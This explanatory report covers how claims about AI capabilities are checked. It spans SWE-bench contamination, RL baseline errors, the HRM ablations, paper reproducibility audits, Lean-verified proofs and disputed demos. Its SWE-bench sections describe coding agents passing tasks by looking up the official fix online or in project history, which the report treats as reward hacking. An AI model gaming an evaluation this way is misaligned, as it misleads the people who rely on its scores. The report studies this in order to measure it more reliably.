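Not everyone used the corrected benchmark. At the start of January 2026 the Chinese developer IQuest Lab announced that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small open-weight model, had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and GPT-5.1 (76.3%). IQuest had published its transcripts, and users of X and Reddit soon found runs in which the model had looked up later changes to the code. In a second discussion on Hacker News, a SWE-bench maintainer said that a fix already existed and asked testers to use the latest version. IQuest revised its score to 76.2%.

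The 5.2-point difference equals 26 of the 500 tasks and moved the model from first to last among the three. The order of the three revised scores means little, though, because they are so close and the standard error of a score near 76% on 500 tasks is about 1.9 points. One commenter leaned toward an honest oversight, because a company that meant to deceive would hardly have published the evidence. Another replied that the developers can't have read their own transcripts.

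Concern then spread to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. In May 2026 Datacurve, a startup that sells coding data to AI developers, published an audit reporting leaked fixes there too, though it later withdrew some of its own numbers. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and the Composer models that run in it, gave a more detailed account in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor had an AI agent read 731 transcripts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max working on SWE-bench Pro. The agent saw the task and the transcript but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of the transcripts, the model found the official fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

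Cursor then closed the leaks and ran the tests again. It removed the project's history before the agent started, and it blocked internet access except to sites the agent might need for installing software. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard set-up | Leaks closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
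| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The transcript audit shows how often a model looked up solutions, while the rerun shows how much its score depended on them. If Opus 4.8 Max had been unable to solve any of the tasks it looked up, closing the leaks would have cut its SWE-bench Pro score from 87.1% to about 32% (37% of 87.1). The score fell only to 73.0%. Assuming that closing the leaks didn't affect the other tasks, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the looked-up tasks without help.

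Closing the leaks also changed the ranking. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for the multilingual test, Opus 4.6 Max rose from fifteenth to eighth, while Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last. The older Opus model lost less than a point on either test, which fits the SWE-bench team's remark in 2025 that only recent models exploited the leak. Their "tiny fraction" may well have been accurate then, but it became outdated as models got better at searching.

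Datacurve and Cursor both have something to gain from such findings. A company that sells coding data profits if developers lose faith in public tests. Cursor promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which it builds from private code and which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. But Cursor's own model fell the most on SWE-bench Pro, a result that a company trying to flatter itself would not have published. Cursor also used copies of the test environment in its test that predated the maintainers' latest repairs. The size of the gap depends on the prompt, because models looked for the fix more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Blocking the web also deprives an agent of documentation that a programmer would normally consult, so some of the fall may come from losing legitimate help.

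Several commenters on Hacker News doubted that looking up the fix was cheating, since a sensible programmer would check whether somebody had already solved the problem. Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. Whether looking up the fix matters depends on the capability claim. A company that advertises a score on SWE-bench implies that its model can repair bugs nobody has repaired yet, which have no fix to look up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that follows this reading, in which the institute cuts off network access and removes the later history.

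### Wrong answers that pass

An agent may also work honestly, fail to fix the bug and still pass. The project's programmers wrote the tests for their own fix, so the tests can miss errors in a different one. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests and ran them on solutions that agents had already submitted. It found 345 solutions that SWE-bench had wrongly passed, and the corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

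Code can pass a stricter set of tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed solutions from five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The solutions came from Epoch AI's runs, and the reviewers saw almost none of the debugging clutter that agents leave behind. The maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that had passed. Because maintainers also reject some work by people, METR included the original human solutions as a control. A low acceptance rate does not make the SWE-bench score false, but it does mean the score is evidence that a model can satisfy these tests rather than that it can do a programmer's job.

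### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The tests in SWE-bench can also be too strict, which was one of two reasons OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. The company had a stake in it, having released a version called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI did this partly because it needed to measure how well its models could act on their own to judge their risks. Experts had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair.

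By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports serious defects in 59.4% of these tasks.

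Most of the defective tasks had tests that checked for details missing from the task description. One test required a particular function name, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. In one case, the official change had fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them, and the rate among the others is probably much lower. Still, it amounts to 82 of the 138 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If those 82 tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best scores were already within three points of that.

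OpenAI's second reason was that models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of those transcripts, the model recalled that a later release of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the task description did not mention. To see how common this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the official fix, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

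This shows that the three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points they gained as a result, since a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for criticizing the benchmark because, according to METR, Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published its examples, including those showing that its own model had seen tasks, and Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

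OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the test's 731 public tasks. AI agents working under human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a separate panel of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The best models were scoring 80.3% by then. By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task would have scored only 65.9%, so at least 14 points must have come from broken tasks. The engineers found overly lenient tests in only 9.4% of tasks, so leniency could explain at most 9.4 of those points, leaving around five unexplained. In those cases the models must have met requirements that the task left out or misstated, by guessing well, remembering the fix or, as Cursor's transcripts suggest, looking it up.

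## Retraining to test claims about methods

Some capability claims are about causes. A developer may say that a model scores 70% on a maths test and that a new training method raised the score from 50%, or that a new architecture (the arrangement of the model's calculations) explains the result. Rerunning the finished model can confirm the 70%, but testing the claimed cause requires a second model trained without the new method or architecture, and the developer may never have built one.

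The most direct test is an ablation, which means training the model again with one part removed or replaced and nothing else changed. A cheaper check is to measure the starting model properly, since a claimed gain is the difference between two scores:

apparent gain = score after training − score before training

A mistake that lowers only the "before" score increases the apparent gain by the same number of points.

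### Small reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It published the weights and described the training but kept the training data and code private. Its most surprising claim was that it had taught a sibling model, R1-Zero, to reason by reinforcement learning alone. In this kind of training, the model attempts many problems without seeing worked solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the weights change so that rewarded answers become more likely. DeepSeek reported that this training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. Running R1-Zero could not test whether reinforcement learning alone had produced the gain, since a model trained on worked solutions might have scored the same.

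Within days of DeepSeek's report, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues tried its training method on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They used small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, only guessed, but one with 3 billion learned to try combinations, check them and start again, much as DeepSeek had described. Pan put the cost at under $30 and cautioned that the result covered only this game.

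Junxian He's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 maths problems and reported that the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 52.4% to 77.2%. The run took about a day and a half on 32 graphics chips, or some 1,150 chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $2,300 to $3,500.

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University had more trouble with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the 2024 AIME for its own reinforcement learning run on that model. The team's first attempt with DeepSeek's algorithm reached only 30%, and they got to 50% after making several changes to the training. The effect was real at this size too, but DeepSeek's description had not been enough to reproduce it on the first try.

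None of these groups repeated the training on DeepSeek's own base model, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The groups also left out the later stages of the R1 recipe, which add training on worked examples. They confirmed that the central idea works on smaller models, for maths and a number puzzle, but all three used Qwen models, which turned out to matter.

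### Starting scores that were too low

Later papers had stranger findings. Some reported that a model got better at maths after reinforcement learning (RL) on a single problem, or when the reward was its own confidence or even random. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers of this kind in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Posts on X about the seven had drawn between 50,000 and more than 500,000 views each.

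Without retraining any models, the critics compared each paper's score for the model before training with the score in Qwen's official releases or in a standardised evaluation called Sober Reasoning. Most of the papers had reported a much lower starting score. In several cases the model scored worse after training than the starting model did in a proper test.

Harness settings can produce such gaps, as they do in reruns. A base model is especially likely to lose points over the format of its answers, because it has had little training in following instructions. Reinforcement learning can teach it to fit the test format, which raises its score even if its maths hasn't improved. Chandak and colleagues argued that a better prompt or a few worked examples could have the same effect without any further training.

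The first paper on their list, *Spurious Rewards*, gives an idea of the size of the problem. It reported a score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 before training, while Sober Reasoning had measured 64.3%. The table shows the paper's reported gains, in percentage points, and the gains that would remain if the final scores are correct but the model started at 64.3%.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% |
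|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | about 6 |
| The right answer format | 16.4 | about 1 |

Rewarding the format alone raised the score by 16.4 points, close to the 15-point difference between the two starting scores. This would be expected if the low starting score was mostly due to format.

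However, a reader of the critique pointed out a weakness in the right-hand column, which compares a "before" score from one set-up with an "after" score from another. If the better set-up added 15 points to every model, the original gains would stand. That seems unlikely, because the model trained on correct answers would then score about 93%, whereas Qwen's instruction-tuned version gets about 84% on the full MATH test. But a smaller boost to the trained models is quite possible and would restore part of the gains.

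The same reader thought 49% was believable because Qwen's paper reports only 55.4% for the starting model. The critics answered that this figure is for the full MATH test, and that two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8% on the 500-problem version. They agreed that someone should test the starting and trained models in the same set-up, but as far as they knew, the trained weights had not been released, so outsiders could not do it. The reader ended up thinking that the criticized papers offered too little evidence for their conclusions, which is a milder and fairer criticism than saying they were wrong.

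One of those two measurements also affects the R1 reproductions. The 63.6% comes from later work by He's own group, which had used 52.4% as its starting score in January. With the higher starting score, the gain in the January reproduction falls from about 25 points to about 14, which is still substantial.

*Spurious Rewards* had itself reported that the odd rewards often failed with other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. It described the training as eliciting reasoning rather than teaching it. The paper and its critics therefore agree that much of the ability was already in the Qwen model, but they disagree about whether bringing it out required reinforcement learning.

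Later experiments help explain why random rewards could have an effect. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a toy problem with two choices that have the same average reward, so training should not favour either. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, behaved as expected. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used for R1, drifted towards whichever choice the model already favoured. If a model's usual method of solving maths problems is also its best one, random rewards could raise its score by making it use that method more often.

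*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which He co-wrote, tested the surprising recipes on different models and tasks. Many worked only when the model was already good at the task. They did little on harder tasks, where ordinary reinforcement learning still helped. The basic recipe behind R1 has thus held up better than the variants that attracted much attention.

### What drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

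A score can also be real even if the published explanation for it is wrong. In June 2025 Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, published a paper on its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, HRM reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Sapient credited a brain-inspired architecture in which a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns. Posts about HRM on X drew more than 4 million views.

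The ARC Prize Foundation first checked Sapient's score by running HRM on 100 hidden tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, from a run that took just over nine hours and cost $148.50. Sapient's 41% came from the 400 public evaluation tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, so the nine-point drop is only 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. The hidden tasks may also be somewhat harder, since nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected around 10% or less from a model that had merely overfitted to the public tasks, and called 32% impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM got 2%.

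The foundation then ran the ablations, replacing HRM's two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may account for some of the gap.

HRM's outer loop, a less prominent part of the design, made a much larger difference. It feeds the model's draft answer back in for revision. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered most during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still beat a model trained with a single pass by more than 15 points.

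Another ablation varied the training data. Sapient had trained the original model on the example pairs of 960 tasks, including the 400 tasks on which it then tested the model. The training data left out the test pairs used for scoring, so the answers did not leak. But when the foundation trained HRM on those 400 tasks alone, the model still scored 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from fitting the puzzles in the test, not from skills learned on other puzzles. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code number and cannot attempt one whose number it didn't see in training, so even a genuine 41% would be limited evidence about reasoning in general.

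In answer to questions during the analysis, Sapient's researchers said that showing the model a puzzle's other examples instead of a code number had worked well on larger datasets of the same kind, but that code numbers did much better on the small ARC set. The foundation did not test that comparison. It reports no response from them to its main finding, that the hierarchy contributed little.

A later model supports the finding. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaces HRM's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters but keeps the repeated revision. It reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize gave it first place in its 2025 paper awards. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the model's score depends on a step at test time, in which it solves many rotated or recoloured versions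 of a puzzle and takes a majority vote. Since this step comes after training, they could study it with the published weights, without retraining.

### SAI's audit of 168 papers

Checkers picked HRM and the reinforcement learning papers because they were famous and surprising, so these cases are weak evidence of how often claims about methods hold up. An audit of every paper in a fixed group avoids this problem. In July 2026 SAI, a research review company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for talks at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These papers were the top 0.7% of the conference's 23,918 submissions.

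机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how SAI's AI system read each paper, downloaded its code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper item by item. A claim was a stated result that a rerun could check. A paper's score was the share of its claims that SAI reproduced, so a paper could score low even if its main result was reproduced, because many smaller ones failed.

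Only 104 of the 168 papers had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, of which 34 reproduced more than 40% of the paper's claims and eight reproduced more than 80%. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. Using 92 instead of 105 raises the share above 40% from 32% to 37%, and the share above 80% from 7.6% to 8.7%.

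These figures do not mean that the remaining claims were false, because much of the apparent failure came from experiments that SAI did not complete. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or could not fit on its hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. 程 also distinguishes failed reproduction from fraud, but the article opens by saying that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced. Those 58 are the papers that scored 40% or less, and some of their claims did reproduce.

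The obstacles included missing files, incomplete instructions and software libraries that no longer worked together. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly, whether or not the results were right. In other cases the code ran but produced different numbers. Even then the paper may be correct, because the authors may have used settings they didn't publish or the AI agent may have made a mistake.

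A few discrepancies are harder to excuse. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but the released model was made by training 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a "judge" model, but its published code contained neither the judge nor any script that could have produced the table.

In a second effort that summer, Hugging Face ran a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to reproduce papers from the same conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers. Automated judging rated 266 of these (12%) as fully reproduced, and found at least one verified claim in 51% and a false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so the outcome can depend on who does the checking,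 and a single failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper.

The organisers tried to keep small tests from being mistaken for full ones. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026 β Challenge Guide (for agents)* allowed toy versions of an experiment only where the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and required participants to label them. Abid acknowledges that many reproductions were still limited in scale. The 12% is not directly comparable with SAI's results because the papers, teams and standard for success all differed.

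Studies of how well papers document their work can cover far more papers than retraining studies can. *The embrace of open science* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) assessed all 56,800 papers from a decade of five leading AI conferences on seven variables related to reproducibility. Better documentation makes a reproduction easier to attempt, but published code can still be broken or incomplete.

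Cost is the other obstacle. SAI estimated the cost of rerunning each paper's experiments in full at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, but 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive almost $2.2 million. Even if the other 16 papers in that group cost only $100,000 each, repeating all 105 would cost about $4 million, with more than half going to the most expensive paper.

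## Checking proofs and demonstrations

A company may say that its model has solved an open problem or written a working program, or it may film the model doing a job. Such claims come with no score to rerun or training method to repeat. To check a proof, outsiders need the full argument and enough knowledge of the literature to judge whether the result is new. To check a program, they need the code and instructions for running it. A film shows only one performance, which the company picked, so outsiders also need access to the system. Companies sometimes release none of this, as when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography but withheld their methods.

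### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote on X that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then left out the word "listed" in a since-deleted post, quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, which said that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

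Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. According to The Decoder, "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

The error in the claim was the phrase "previously unsolved". The published solutions were not in dispute, so nobody had to check any mathematics to correct it. Bloom could spot the error at once because he maintained the list, but a reader who knew only that the site marked the problems as open would have had no reason for doubt. GPT-5 still showed a useful skill at searching the literature, since it found papers that Bloom had missed.

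AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In May 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and AI systems solved three more of the catalogue's problems in August. Bloom has also worked with Epoch AI to build a more systematic test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. A model gets credit only for a proof or disproof that a computer can check, and it has a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. This low score is compatible with the announced successes because the benchmark also counts the problems a model fails to solve.

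### First Proof

Using problems whose solutions nobody has published can avoid confusion over old solutions. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems of the kind that researchers meet on the way to a larger result. They had already solved the problems and kept the answers encrypted for just over a week.

Even this did not rule out all earlier work. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that a nearly identical proof to the one for problem 9 already existed, and that a sketch of the proof for problem 1 was in an archived copy of its author's website. In the organisers' own tests, AI models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct.

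OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). The company had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but believed it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

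The correction took six days and depended on specialists who volunteered their time. Anyone outside the field can mistake a wrong proof for a right one, and mathematicians at OpenAI had believed this proof was correct.

It was also unclear how much of the work on the five remaining proofs the model had done. First Proof's rules barred human mathematical input. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts, and had asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, staff had picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Outsiders could check the proofs, but they could not test whether the model would produce them unaided, because it was an internal model still in training.

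The organisers tightened the rules for a second round and admitted only publicly available models. OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the terms. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers, whereas checking a typical proof takes half a year or more. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten right. A system that researchers in Zurich and Aarhus built around the same model got six or seven. It could consult other companies' models when it got stuck. The scores are ranges because the graders accepted proofs with minor, easily patched flaws, and some answers were borderline.

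### How Lean checked the Riemann proof

A computer can remove most of this uncertainty if the proof is written in a language it can check. The most widely used such language is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) credits Lean with reducing the need for repeated checking by hand. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from an axiom or from something already proved, and rejects any step that does not. A person or a program has to fill in any step that a written proof might skip as obvious.

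On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. No written paper accompanied the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of code. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, gives the proof's length as more than 250,000 pages.

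The next day the maintainers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. They checked whether the formal statement was right, whether the code compiled, whether it proved that statement and not another one, and whether the proof was valid. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published these four questions for AI-generated proofs nine days earlier.

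A day was enough to check the proof because a proof checker only has to confirm each small step, without following the overall argument, and many processors can share the work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors. Sutherland then exported the proof to a single 62-gigabyte file and ran other checkers on it. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

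A checker could have a bug, so outsiders ran several, written by different people in different programming languages. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) notes that two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks also used the exported file, which cannot run code, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have interfered.

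Sutherland's log also shows how a false alarm might have started. Older versions of two checkers could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A third checker reached its default step limit on five modules, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. Someone who had run only those programs without reading the error messages carefully could have posted that the proof had failed.

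By contrast, mathematicians were still working through a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo four days after Alpöge's release. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as a 900-page draft, written without AI, which Masullo had shared with colleagues months before. Although the draft is a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's proof, people have to read it to check it.

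### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Written out, the version in Mathlib is short. For every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The Riemann hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known are zeros of the zeta function. The function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point too.

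A mistake in such a list of exceptions can completely change the theorem. If the statement also excluded every s whose real part lies between 0 and 1, where all the difficult zeros are, it would be a result known since 1896, and Lean would still accept the proof. A proof also establishes nothing if its author has assumed the conclusion as an extra axiom.

Outsiders ruled out both problems here. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib well before there was a proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the argument. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in the new code was exactly the one in Mathlib, and Sutherland found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also cautions that a companion result, called the generalised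 Riemann hypothesis, covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Readers who know a broader version of that hypothesis might otherwise overestimate the claim.

Such judgements are harder when no agreed formal statement exists in advance. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean. But the proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. Mathematicians would have to decide whether this met the institute's formulation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted, and running more proof checkers would not have helped them decide.

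A valid proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone has learned something from it. Williams writes that the Riemann proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. People made faster progress in understanding the result after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that outside researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A simpler proof is better confirmation than another run of the same file because it reaches the result by an argument that people have understood.

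### Disputes over credit

An account of where a result came from can be misleading even when the result is correct. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in maths and computer science from an internal version of Astra, each with a Lean proof. The announcement's original text said that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026, a post also called *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

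Two mathematicians objected. One of the results concerns how tightly balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, wrote that the first new idea OpenAI's paper claimed was a step that applies a tool called the Mellin transform. The step had appeared in a 2016 paper that Miller co-wrote and OpenAI did not cite. That paper was the first hit when Miller searched Google for the relevant terms.

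Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge made a similar complaint about a group theory result whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity for ignoring the earlier progress.

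OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper and changed the announcement. The later version, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, refers only to "a long-standing open problem" in each case. On 16 August Miller added that OpenAI had still not answered his own messages.

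The complaints did not concern the truth of the results, and Miller was "deeply impressed" by the one about packing balls. It is less clear whether the missing citation amounts to misconduct. Miller told Scientific American that it looked deliberate, but he also allows in his essay that the model may be unable to trace its ideas to their sources. The second explanation has some support. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Nature of an "egregious" lack of citations in the answers of all the models in the second round, and most of those systems did not come from OpenAI's own staff. Either way, the claim that still holds is smaller than the original one. It is that Astra solved the problems, partly by combining recent ideas that people had already published.

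The Lean proofs also don't show how often Astra fails. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

The Navier–Stokes result led to a sharper dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related equations, and Buckmaster said that news of their result had reached OpenAI before the company developed its proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged that the method was similar but told reporters, according to Scientific American, that the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs. To settle the dispute, an outsider would need records of what information OpenAI's staff and models had received, and when.

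### The Devin video

Companies also make claims by showing a system at work. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". One of its videos showed Devin working on a job from Upwork, a site where customers hire freelancers. In the video's description, Cognition invited viewers to watch Devin make money there.

The next month Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the customer's posting and the public code involved. The customer had asked for instructions on running image-recognition software on a rented Amazon server, and the video did not show Devin delivering them. Some of the bugs Devin fixed were in files it had written itself. Brown got the software working in about 36 minutes, while the time stamps in the video spanned more than six hours.

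Brown used only a recording, a job advertisement and some public code to show that Devin had not done the job as the customer described it. The video was still evidence that Devin could write and run code with little help, but viewers could not tell how often it succeeded. Outsiders could test this once Cognition put Devin on general sale in December 2024. The research lab Answer.AI chose 20 tasks for Devin and reported in January 2025 that it had completed three and failed 14, with three inconclusive.

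### Cursor's web browser

On 14 January 2026 the coding company Cursor described an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents spent about a week building a web browser from scratch. It published the code, more than a million lines, with a short video. Michael Truell, its chief executive, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the post drew more than 6 million views.

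A program is easier to check than a video, since anyone can try to run it. Two days later, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) tried to run Cursor's code and reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that it failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either, according to the report. Cursor had supplied no instructions and had not said which version produced the video. embedding-shapes acknowledged that Cursor's blog post never said outright that the browser worked.

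Other readers disputed the claim that the project was built "from scratch". On Hacker News, nindalf listed components that the project had borrowed, including parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine, and a ready-made JavaScript engine, though Truell had advertised a custom one.

Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer in charge, answered in the discussion as wilsonzlin. Lin uploaded a newer version that fixed the build and agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves. But Lin denied that the agents had merely combined existing software, and named several large pieces they were developing, including most of the page layout.

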